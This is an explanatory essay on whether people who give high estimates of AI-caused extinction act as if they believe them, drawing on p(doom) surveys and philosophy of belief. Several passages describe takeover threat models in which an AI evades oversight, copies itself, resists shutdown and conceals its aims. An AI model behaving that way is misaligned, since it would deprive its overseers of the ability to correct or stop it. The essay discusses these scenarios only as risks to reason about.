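# Belief in belief, and whether people who say AI may kill everyone act as if they believe it

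## What people say about AI catastrophe, and the charge that they do not act on it

A person has belief in belief when she thinks that she believes something, or that she ought to, but does not expect what would happen if it were true. Writers first used the idea to make sense of religious belief. People now also apply it to the claim by some well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI may well kill everyone, perhaps within ten years. The dispute is over whether the people who say this also expect it, and whether their savings, families and jobs are evidence either way.

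Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two main forms of the feared catastrophe. In the first, people use very capable AI to make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. In the second, people lose control of an AI with aims its makers did not intend, and it evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and ends up acting against humans. The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, which several companies are trying to build. Nobody in the debate thinks today's chatbots are about to escape human control.

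Much of the vocabulary comes from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason carefully about uncertain matters. It is centred on LessWrong, a discussion site founded in 2009 by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Rationalists like to state a belief as a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. They combine credences with stakes by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of £10. Likewise, a one-in-ten chance that eight billion people die means 800 million expected deaths. So someone can treat a 10% risk as an emergency while thinking survival nine times as likely as extinction.

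The other term a newcomer needs is "timelines", a person's estimate of when AI able to transform or end human life will arrive. These estimates have shortened quickly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now says ten or perhaps less, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In the latest round, summarised by the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing,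 they gave even odds by 2098.

### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as rationalist shorthand, spread among AI researchers, and had reached ordinary newspapers by September 2026. It has no agreed definition. People use it for different outcomes and time periods, with different assumptions about the world in the meantime, and they often don't state any of these.

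In the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)*, Barnard imagines two people who give the same number but mean different outcomes. One means that machines strip humans for their atoms. The other means a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well, but humanity misses almost all of what the future could have held. The difference matters a great deal when inferring beliefs from behaviour, because a person who expects the slow loss of power has no particular reason to doubt that she will live to draw a pension. Another LessWrong post, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), argues that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with an existential risk of 90% or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, so it would cover an outcome that most people would not call doom, in which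 AI leaves humans the Solar System and takes the other galaxies within reach.

Differences in time period cause as much trouble. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. On the crude assumption that the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year, or about 1% over the coming decade. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage would want to know which period was meant.

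People who repeat these estimates also tend to lose the time period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend), posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post accurately but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

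The same p(doom) can also combine different estimates. The probability of doom from superintelligence is roughly the probability that somebody builds it multiplied by the probability of doom if they do. Someone who is sure it will be built and thinks it 20% likely to be fatal has a p(doom) of 20%. So does someone who thinks it 25% likely to be built and 80% likely to be fatal if it is. These two people would disagree about nearly every practical question. In a thread copied into the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky makes the related complaint that a useful figure would be conditional on what governments and companies do. A commenter under the post raises a problem with conditional figures. If the question is about building superintelligence soon with present techniques, a person who expects the techniques to improve will give a higher number than her actual forecast,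 and somebody else will then quote it as her forecast.

Real warnings are often conditional in this way. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He also warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neither statement is a forecast that everyone will be dead by a given date, though both circulated as support for one.

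The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026, shows how much an estimate can change with the period and the condition attached to it. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Each expert answered for three dates and under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant; under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median answers were as follows.

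| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel gave both the largest and the smallest figure for the same kind of event, and the largest is 125 times the smallest. That event is much less severe than extinction.

### Current estimates

Hubinger's figure is among the more precise in circulation because it specifies an outcome (all humans dead) and a period (ten years). He also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, but most retellings dropped that qualification. A day later the BBC put the same ten-year figure to Hinton, who said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hinton was accepting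 a number an interviewer offered, which is weaker than volunteering one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, puts the chance of extinction in under ten years above 50%, the Indian business paper Mint reports.

Other well-known estimates have no dates. Elon Musk has said about 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anybody dies. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky at above 95%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

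Prominent people who volunteer a number are hardly a random sample, so surveys are a better guide to the profession's views. AI Impacts asks researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that Kauk (2026) reuses in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Pooling three versions of the question, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. But only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts itself thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published,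 and the field had changed a good deal in that time.

The main version of the question has no time limit and includes disempowerment without death, so its 10% is not comparable to Hubinger's 10%, which is for extinction within ten years. A time limit seems to make little difference to the answers, though. Some respondents get a version that says "within a hundred years", and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method reports that in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within the century, or many of them may be choosing a round number to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", but the survey results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

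Estimates of the risk are higher when "catastrophe" is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a person could agree with every one of those judgments without expecting AI to kill them.

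At the low end, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford's larger objection is that such forecasts can't be checked in the usual way, by setting a deadline and waiting, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Hinton and LeCun would more or less agree. But people often act on hunches, and one would expect a hunch that everyone may be dead in ten years to affect how a person lives.

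### The charge

The simplest version of the charge is that people who say AI may kill everyone do not believe it, because they would live differently if they did, and they do not.

Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If a passenger said her plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing and then boarded it anyway, the other passengers would not believe she meant it. Critics make the same charge against people with a high p(doom), who say the world may end within a decade but have pensions, toddlers and perhaps jobs at the companies they are warning about.

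The charge that people do not act on their warnings about AI is easily confused with the charge that the warnings are insincere. Many people held that the warnings of September 2026 were marketing, meant to make AI companies' products sound powerful. Big Technology (2026) rejects that theory because the warnings invite pauses and regulation just when the companies need to grow, and says that many in the industry earnestly hold these fears. Alex Turner, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June, likewise wrote that many of his colleagues believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Such testimony is a fair answer to the charge of lying, but not to the charge about conduct, which grants that the researchers may be sincere but doubts that they expect what they describe to happen.

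The charge extends well beyond researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks what effect the belief has on people who hear the news, perhaps remark on it, and within the hour ask a chatbot to draft an email. Something similar may be true of the experts. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This kind of gap makes people suspicious, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because the samples and methods differ and a person can think a risk is serious without worrying about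 it most.

People use the charge in two ways. Sceptics use it to discredit the speaker and, through the speaker, the warning. They see that someone's life looks ordinary from outside, and conclude that the person doesn't really believe the stated probability and that nobody need take it seriously. Some of the people accused have acted in ways that fit their words. Soares has put nothing into his retirement account for a decade, and Jacob Coxon, whose warning Hubinger was backing, had just resigned from Anthropic.

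Believers also ask whether their own actions are consistent with what they say. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 40%, and notices that she has just signed a 30-year mortgage without hesitating, may feel that she has something to explain. She might decide that she picked up the 40% from her friends and lower it, keep the 40% and reconsider the mortgage, or find that the mortgage makes sense even at 40%. She need not conclude that she never believed the estimate. Rationalists have a particular reason to check themselves this way, because they know how easily people come to use a number for social purposes. Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead, which he thinks fills the same psychological role.

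## The invisible dragon: professing a belief and expecting it to be true

The charge against people who warn about AI depends on a distinction between saying something, even sincerely, and expecting it to be true. Writers on LessWrong usually explain the distinction with a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees a ladder, empty paint cans and an old tricycle, and Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor offers to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan replies that it floats. An infrared sensor won't detect the fire because it gives off no heat, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body.

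Sagan asks what the difference is between such a dragon and no dragon at all. He concludes that claims which no observation could count against are "veridically worthless", however inspiring they may be. The problem is that the owner has a special explanation ready for every test, not simply that the dragon is invisible. If footprints appeared in the flour as the visitor watched, Sagan says, even a sceptic would have to admit that something was there. The argument was not new, and the blog post *Sagan's wet candle* (2018) calls it an uncredited knockoff of parables by the philosophers John Wisdom and Antony Flew. Flew used his version, about an invisible gardener whom no fence or bloodhound can detect, to ask whether a religious claim that rules nothing out asserts anything.

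All of this is about the claim. Sagan says little about the person making it, except that something funny is going on inside that person's head, possibly a dream or a hallucination.

### The advance excuse

Yudkowsky retold the story in his July 2007 essay *Belief in Belief*. In his version the visitors propose to listen for breathing, measure the carbon dioxide in the air and throw a bag of flour. Each time, the claimant explains why the test will find nothing before it is done, which he can do only if he already knows what it will find. Somebody who was hallucinating a dragon, or was honestly mistaken about one, would expect the flour to show its outline and would be puzzled when it didn't. Yudkowsky concludes that somewhere in his mind the claimant has an accurate picture of a garage with no dragon in it, which is nearly the opposite of Sagan's guess about hallucination.

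Yudkowsky's explanation has three parts. The first is the model that controls what the claimant expects to see, which needs no words. Most people who open a garage door expect to see no dragon without ever thinking "there is no dragon in my garage". The second is the sentence "There is a dragon in my garage", which the claimant may sincerely hold but which has no connection to what he expects to see. The third is an act of protection, in which he notices that a test would go badly for the sentence and avoids the test. He may be protecting the belief itself, or his picture of himself as someone who believes it, the discoverer who saw what everybody else had missed. He can do this without thinking "I want to go on believing this", as long as he flinches from the prospect of admitting that he doesn't believe it.

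Some arithmetic shows why the advance excuse is odd. Suppose someone is 90% sure that she has a dragon, and thinks dragons are as likely as not to breathe out carbon dioxide. If nothing else could raise the meter's reading, she should put the chance of a positive result at 45%, which is a good reason to be curious. If the meter registers nothing, her confidence should fall to about 82%. After five independent tests of the same quality, all negative, it should be about 22%. The dragon owner's confidence never falls, even though he treats the chance of a positive reading as zero, as someone without a dragon would.

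Yudkowsky supports this account with the parable and by relying on readers to recognise the flinch in themselves, not with an experiment. Some readers did not recognise it. Under the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Belief*, a commenter who said that nearly everyone they knew was religious had never met anyone who behaved like the dragon owner and wasn't plainly lying. The Christians this commenter knew expected their prayers to work, got frustrated when they didn't, and explained the failure afterwards. Another commenter had a friend, then training for the Catholic priesthood, who held that prayer works as long as nobody is testing it.

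These are anecdotes, but they show why the timing of an excuse matters. Someone who makes an excuse after a test fails may well have expected it to succeed, and her frustration is decent evidence that she did. If she makes the excuse before the test, that is evidence that she expected it to fail.

### Five things to keep apart

People use the word "believe" loosely enough to hide most of these distinctions. Yudkowsky lists five things that a careful thinker should keep apart: a proposition P, wanting P, believing P, wanting to believe P, and believing that one believes P. For example, a woman's brother tells her that he has stopped drinking, and P is the proposition that he has.

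| | In the example |
|---|---|
| P | The brother has stopped drinking, whatever anybody thinks. |
| Wanting P | She hopes that he has stopped. |
| Believing P | She expects him to be sober on Sunday, and a bottle under his sink would surprise her. |
| Wanting to believe P | She wishes she could trust him, perhaps because she thinks a good sister would. |
| Believing that she believes P | When a friend asks, she says that he has stopped, means it, and thinks of herself as someone who trusts him. |

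P is a fact about the brother and the rest are facts about her, and some can be true while others are false. He may have stopped while she is sure he hasn't, or she may trust him completely and wish she didn't. Yudkowsky is interested in the case where she wants to believe P and thinks she believes it, but doesn't expect him to be sober.

If she locks up the wine before her brother comes to lunch, that is weak evidence that she doubts he has stopped drinking, because she might do it to spare him temptation even if she were certain he had. It would be stronger evidence if a friend suggested ringing his flatmate and she answered at once that the flatmate has always held a grudge against him, since that suggests she expects the flatmate to say he still drinks.

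Yudkowsky recommends mathematical logic as training for this sort of distinction, because logicians have to separate a proof of P from a proof that P is provable. One commenter objected that a proof that P is provable sounds like a good proof of P. Another replied that it is just as good for anyone who trusts the system of axioms, but it is not a proof within that system. Similarly, when the sister sincerely says she believes her brother, her statement is good evidence of what she expects only to someone who already trusts her reports about herself, and she may be no better able to check those reports than her friends are.

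### Dennett's version and Yudkowsky's

The phrase "belief in belief" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who meant something narrower by it. In his book about religion, *Breaking the Spell* (2006), people who believe in belief in God think that believing in God is good, and that they should encourage it in others and strengthen it in themselves when it weakens. This is an opinion about the value of a belief, and a person can hold it whether or not she has the belief. Dennett thinks that just about everybody who believes in God also believes in belief in God. An atheist can too, if she thinks that faith would be a wonderful state of mind. A person can also have a belief without thinking it good to have, though this is rarer. Dennett says that if he found himself believing in poltergeists, he would be embarrassed and might take steps to cure himself.

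He finds the same attitude outside religion, for instance towards democracy and the rule of law. The physicist Paul Davies has defended belief in free will, arguing that it may be "a fiction worth maintaining".

Yudkowsky widened the phrase "belief in belief" to include the person who believes that she believes. She is mistaken about herself, whereas Dennett's believer in belief need not be mistaken about anything. Yudkowsky also argued that people can't normally admit to themselves that they only believe in belief. If the virtue lies in believing, someone who notices that she merely approves of believing has noticed that she lacks the virtue. Davies can recommend his fiction openly without contradicting this argument, because he recommends it for other people. Dennett remarks that Davies doesn't seem to think he needs the protection himself.

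Yudkowsky also complained that Dennett's version is too verbal, because he thought it unrealistic that the dragon owner would think "it is beneficial to believe in my dragon". He preferred to say that the owner anticipates as if there were no dragon, and makes excuses as if he believed in the belief. Their views are closer on this point than Yudkowsky suggests, since Dennett describes people whose faith is slipping and who look for a new creed because of a "nameless dread" they have never put into words.

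The difference between the two versions matters when the phrase is applied to AI. In Dennett's sense, a researcher believes in belief in AI catastrophe if she thinks it good that people take the danger seriously, perhaps because worried engineers are more careful. Nearly anyone who expected a catastrophe would think so too. So evidence that she wants the belief to spread, or that she would lose face by giving it up, doesn't show that she lacks it. A critic who uses the phrase as an accusation also has to claim that she doesn't expect the catastrophe she describes.

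Yudkowsky accepts that someone can both want to believe something and expect it to be true, and he thinks the problem is much less severe when they do. If the sister who wants to trust her brother also believes he is sober, she will expect the flatmate to confirm it and will let her friend ring. She may even agree in advance to change her mind if the news is bad. Her wish to go on trusting him can still distort her judgment. Unless she is completely certain, she has some reason to avoid the call, and she might be slower than a stranger to accept what the flatmate says.

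### Professing, cheering and belief as attire

Over the next few days Yudkowsky published several more essays on beliefs that do not control what people expect to happen. In *Bayesian Judo* he recounts meeting a man at a dinner party who said artificial intelligence was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky asked whether he would prove the man's religion false by building an artificial intelligence. The man retreated, saying he had only meant that a machine could not have emotions like ours. Yudkowsky presents this as a case of a person's expectations not matching what he believes he believes.

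The man's case is weaker evidence than the dragon owner's. The dragon owner sees the awkward consequences from the start, but the man made no excuse until somebody pointed out a consequence he had apparently never considered, and people often restate things they have worded carelessly.

*Professing and Cheering*, another essay in the series, describes a woman on a panel about science and religion who told the audience at length that she believed a pagan creation story in which a primordial cow licks a god into existence. She plainly knew enough science to know better. Yudkowsky concluded that she was not trying to persuade anyone, herself included. She was cheering for paganism, as a football supporter does by holding up a banner, which shows support rather than making a factual claim. This kind of cheering differs from belief in belief because it involves no self-deception.

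Dennett had already suggested that much of what people call religious belief would be better called religious professing. His example is the Catholic doctrine that the wine at Mass becomes the blood of Christ. Sending the wine to a laboratory would be sacrilege, so a believer can act on the doctrine only by saying that she believes it.

In *Belief as Attire*, published on 2 August 2007, Yudkowsky describes beliefs that people wear, like a uniform, to show which group they belong to, a metaphor he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. He uses it to explain how people can be passionate about something they do not anticipate. The strong feeling of belonging to a group can attach to whatever the group says. If that is right, visible distress or calm about the end of the world is poor evidence of whether someone expects it.

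His complaint about people swapping p(doom) figures at parties describes something very like belief as attire. Still, people also get most of their true beliefs from friends, so a number's popularity in someone's circle doesn't settle whether her expectations match it. Words and expectations can also differ for reasons unrelated to groups, such as gut reactions that lag behind considered judgement.

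### Where the test gives the wrong answer

Some people have good reasons for making excuses in advance. One commenter on *Belief in Belief* asked how a believer in atoms would reply if visitors came to the garage and complained that they couldn't hear any breathing. She would tell them, before they listened, that atoms don't breathe, which has the same form as the dragon owner's excuses. But she can also tell them which instruments will detect something, and she will be surprised if they don't. So it is better to ask whether a claimant can name an observation that she expects and a disbeliever does not. One can ask the same of people who dismiss the danger from AI.

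Another commenter noticed that the story assumes the owner has never tried the carbon dioxide meter. Someone who tried it last year, detected nothing, and became a little less sure there was a dragon will now say promptly and honestly that the meter won't show anything. A visitor can't tell her from the owner in the story without knowing whether her confidence fell after the test.

Another objection is that people can make excuses without having an accurate model. A commenter pointed out that students in late-night arguments fend off objections to positions they have barely thought about. "My dragon doesn't interact with anything" rules out every possible test, and a person can say it without knowing what to expect in the garage. This seems right, so Yudkowsky's "must have an accurate model" is too strong. The inference works better for someone who can't use that reply. The same commenter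 observed that believers in a god who answers prayers need him to affect the world, so they have to work out which effects to claim and which to excuse. A person who gets that consistently right probably does know what the world will look like.

The hardest case for the test is a future danger. One reader asked whether any improbable event would look like the invisible dragon before it happens. In 2011 LessWrong reposted the essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Belief*, and a commenter there wrote a dialogue about a dragon that has not arrived yet. Its prophet says that the dragon will turn up some day, and that being eaten is so bad that even a low probability deserves attention. He expects no warning signs and doesn't like to talk about time frames. The commenter was arguing that anyone can escape empirical criticism by turning a belief into a prediction. The dialogue doesn't mention AI, but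 it clearly resembles some warnings about AI.

The dialogue is a fair criticism of warnings with no date and no warning signs, but not of everyone who says that the disaster hasn't happened yet. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the danger is 1% a year and that there is none. After a year without disaster, she should lower her probability for the first view only from 50% to about 49.7%. Both views predict an uneventful year, so she isn't making an excuse when she says so.

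What a person expects to see before any catastrophe can show whether she believes the prediction or only professes it. Hubinger's figure at least comes with a ten-year limit. Someone who thinks that AI systems will come to evade oversight and resist shutdown can say roughly when she expects the first signs, and how far her estimate of the risk would fall if they didn't appear. She may reasonably hold that good behaviour proves little, because a capable system might conceal its aims. But good and bad behaviour can't both raise her estimate, and if she treats whatever the systems do as confirmation, she is reasoning like the dragon's owner.

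### From predictions to conduct

Yudkowsky's test is about what the claimant expects to find when the garage door opens, not where he parks his car or whether he has insured the house. A researcher with a p(doom) of 20% could have a pension and a young child and still pass it completely, by naming dates and early signs and revising her number when they fail to appear. Critics who point to the pension are applying a different test, based on how she lives.

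Dennett used that test before Yudkowsky wrote his essay. He argued in *Breaking the Spell* that people's actions are usually better evidence of what they believe than their words when the results of those actions depend on whether the belief is true, as when someone has to decide whether a gun is loaded. In a 2007 interview, which the blog post *Quote of the Day* (2008) reproduces, he said that many who profess belief in God ask for his help "but do not risk anything on receiving it". He contrasted them with people who give away all their goods because they expect the Apocalypse, and who he thought clearly do believe.

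Dennett also saw a difficulty with the test, which is that someone who wants to believe in God will pray and recite the creed just as a believer does. An observer can't tell from those acts which she is. In the interview he adds that people who believe in belief in God don't want to look so different from real believers, so they respond with the doctrine that it is wrong to count on God for any particular effect. As a result, he says, the two groups behave almost identically. An action is useful evidence of belief only if people who expect a claim to be true are more likely to take that action than people who merely profess the claim.

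Whether someone acts on a belief depends on what they want and what else they could do, neither of which matters to a test about predictions. One of the first commenters on *Belief in Belief* switched from predictions to actions without saying so, and counted it against the dragon owner that he walks into his garage nonchalantly. That is reasonable for a fire-breathing dragon, because nearly everyone wants to avoid being burnt, and staying out of a garage is easy and works. The equivalent is much less obvious for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, since cashing in a pension would not keep her alive.

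## Other reasons why words and conduct come apart

Someone who says that AI may well kill everyone but keeps paying into a pension could be a case of belief in belief. She could also fully expect the catastrophe and have some other reason for living as she does, or she could have no settled expectation. Philosophers and psychologists have described several such possibilities, mostly in work on race, religion or conspiracy theories, and they disagree about what would make her live differently. They have no agreed theory of how beliefs normally affect behaviour. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that psychologists have studied the subject for over a century without explaining when a particular belief will influence what someone does.

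### Belief as readiness to act

The charge against people with a high p(doom) is strongest if believing something means being ready to act on it. Philosophers call this a dispositional account of belief, because it treats belief as a tendency that a person has even when nothing is triggering it, just as a glass sitting in a cupboard is still fragile. The Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain held that a belief is what a person is prepared to act on, and in the 1920s Frank Ramsey called beliefs the maps by which we steer.

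Ramsey also worked out how to calculate a person's confidence from their conduct. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he imagines a walker at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and who could cross a field to ask somebody. Let p be his confidence in the road, r the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and c the trouble of crossing the field. If he walks on, his expected value is pr + (1 − p)w. If he asks, it is r − c. When the field is just wide enough that he doesn't care which he does, the two are equal, so p = 1 − c/(r − w). If the right place is worth £100 more to him than the wrong one, and he would take at most £20 worth of trouble to ask, he is 80% confident.

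If belief is nothing but readiness to act, a gap between words and conduct counts against belief by definition. On that view, a woman who says the chance is 40% but lives exactly like someone at 0% does not have a credence of 40%, however sincere she is. But the formula for p includes r and w as well as c, so an observer can't calculate p from what she does without knowing what the outcomes are worth to her.

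Dispositional accounts of belief can also include thoughts and feelings as well as outward acts. Gilbert Ryle (1949) wrote that someone who believes the ice is thin will say so and object when others deny it, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. By that standard, a researcher who warns the public, argues with sceptics and lies awake imagining human extinction does much of what a believer does, whether or not he saves for retirement.

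Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, notes that a person can have some of these tendencies and lack others. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, their good comments surprise her, and this biases her marking. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality or that she doesn't. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when it has just run a print job. He could tell a son who wants to play games on a plane that it is stable, and a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it is unstable, but it would be most accurate to say when it crashes.

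One tidier answer is that Juliet believes what she judges to be true and the rest is habit. Another is that she believes whatever her behaviour implies. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends a third, that people's degrees of belief may be highly sensitive to context. Someone's p(doom) could then be 30% at a conference and 3% in a mortgage broker's office, and she would be honest in giving either number. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't explain what Juliet believes while she mows the lawn and thinks about neither students nor equality. It also fails to describe her when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Still, the idea is easy to test on beliefs about AI risk, by asking the same person for her p(doom) in both places.

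Schwitzgebel accepts that people can have excuses for not acting as their beliefs would suggest. A skater who thinks the ice is thin may still believe it even if he keeps quiet because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. But Schwitzgebel adds that there must be limits, since with enough excuses we could attribute any belief to anyone. A person with a high p(doom) has a fair excuse for keeping her pension, but if she needed a new excuse for every part of her life, she would start to resemble the person who claims to have a dragon in their garage.

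He applies the same standard to himself. He says that he values family over work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and takes more pleasure in his rising reputation than in his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family matters more, he thinks the best answer is "kind of". He thinks that saying so is partly a commitment, which people keep by slowly working to change their habits. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he defends this standard partly because it encourages people to examine themselves.

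That suits someone trying to take her own p(doom) seriously, but it is less useful to an observer, because calling a belief "in between" describes a mixture of tendencies without explaining what caused it.

### The gut and the stated view

One explanation is that a person's gut response can conflict with their considered judgement. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above its floor. Visitors believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, but some cling to the sides and can't bring themselves to move to the middle. Gendler calls the gut response an alief. It combines how things look, a feeling and an urge to act, and it can persist even while the person consciously thinks it is mistaken. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. As she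 thanked him and said she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it so that she could put the money in it.

Gendler says that a person who is asked directly, or asked to bet, will go with her belief. Her alief affects her flinches, habits and feelings. On the Skywalk, people judge that they are safe but feel that they are in danger. With AI it is usually the reverse. A person who judges that everyone may be dead in ten years feels safe, because nothing around her looks dangerous. Alief can therefore explain why she is cheerful, or why she has never thought to change her regular pension payments. It is a poor explanation of a decision she has worked through on a spreadsheet, because that kind of decision ought to follow her belief.

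In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that his gut feelings about the danger from AI lagged behind his probability estimates. He had spent years on the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and put the probability of one by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and later at more than 10%. Seeing more capable systems made the danger feel real to him in a way that his own arguments had not.

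Carlsmith argues that someone who expects to be more worried once she sees advanced AI up close should be more worried already. If she is consistent, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. If she thinks that in five years the evidence is equally likely to have moved her to 30% or to 2%, she should be at 16% now. Someone at 1% can't consistently think she has more than a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. The rule covers only changes of mind that she thinks the evidence would justify, so expecting to panic when she sees the machines doesn't by itself give her a reason to worry more now.

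Emotions that lag behind beliefs can explain people's calm only for a while. AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2023, so people who were calm because they had never seen anything frightening should be less calm now, even if the probabilities they state are the same.

Schwitzgebel doubts that the line between alief and belief is as sharp as Gendler makes it. Gut responses change with evidence. For example, someone who starts using a new car park may turn the right way out of the office without thinking about it. Considered judgements can be stubborn, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to revise their view of race and intelligence if the evidence turned against it. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is real but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. If these critics are right, when someone still feels calm after ten years of thinking about AI, that calm may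 partly reflect what they have concluded.

It helps to ask how much of a person's behaviour conflicts with what she says she believes. Schwitzgebel agrees that a man who trembles on a glass floor believes it will hold, because the trembling is a narrow exception. A researcher whose only mismatch is that she feels no dread is in a similar position. One who takes a normal 2050 for granted in all her plans, inferences and passing remarks is more like Juliet.

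### Beliefs held at one remove

A person may also fail to act on a belief that no gut feeling opposes, because the belief never reached the part of her mind that makes plans. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) proposes that the mind keeps a store of representations that it treats as facts and uses freely as premises for drawing conclusions and deciding what to do. Sperber calls these intuitive beliefs. The store also contains thoughts about other thoughts, so Mary can store "Peter believes that the Earth is flat" without treating it as a fact that the Earth is flat.

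People sometimes accept a claim as part of a larger thought that gives them a reason to accept it. One of Sperber's examples is the thought that science has shown a daily glass of wine to benefit the heart. If Mary accepts this, she will sincerely agree that wine is good for the heart, but she may hold that claim only as something science has shown, without automatically combining it with everything else she knows. Sperber calls this a reflective belief. People often go on to believe the claim on its own, as when a traveller hears from a railway clerk that the last train is at 11:45 and then simply believes that it is. Sperber argues that they can't always do so, because the claim may include ideas they only half understand. A believer can accept the doctrine of the Trinity on authority without being able to reason freely from it, and she might run into contradictions if she tried.

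Nearly everyone only half understands the idea of superintelligence. A person could treat "many experts say there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" as a plain fact, give 10% as her own view when asked, and never use it in making plans. Unlike Yudkowsky's dragon owner, she need not secretly disbelieve what she says, and she has no test to avoid. This may best explain why many Americans find chatbots helpful even though they told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity.

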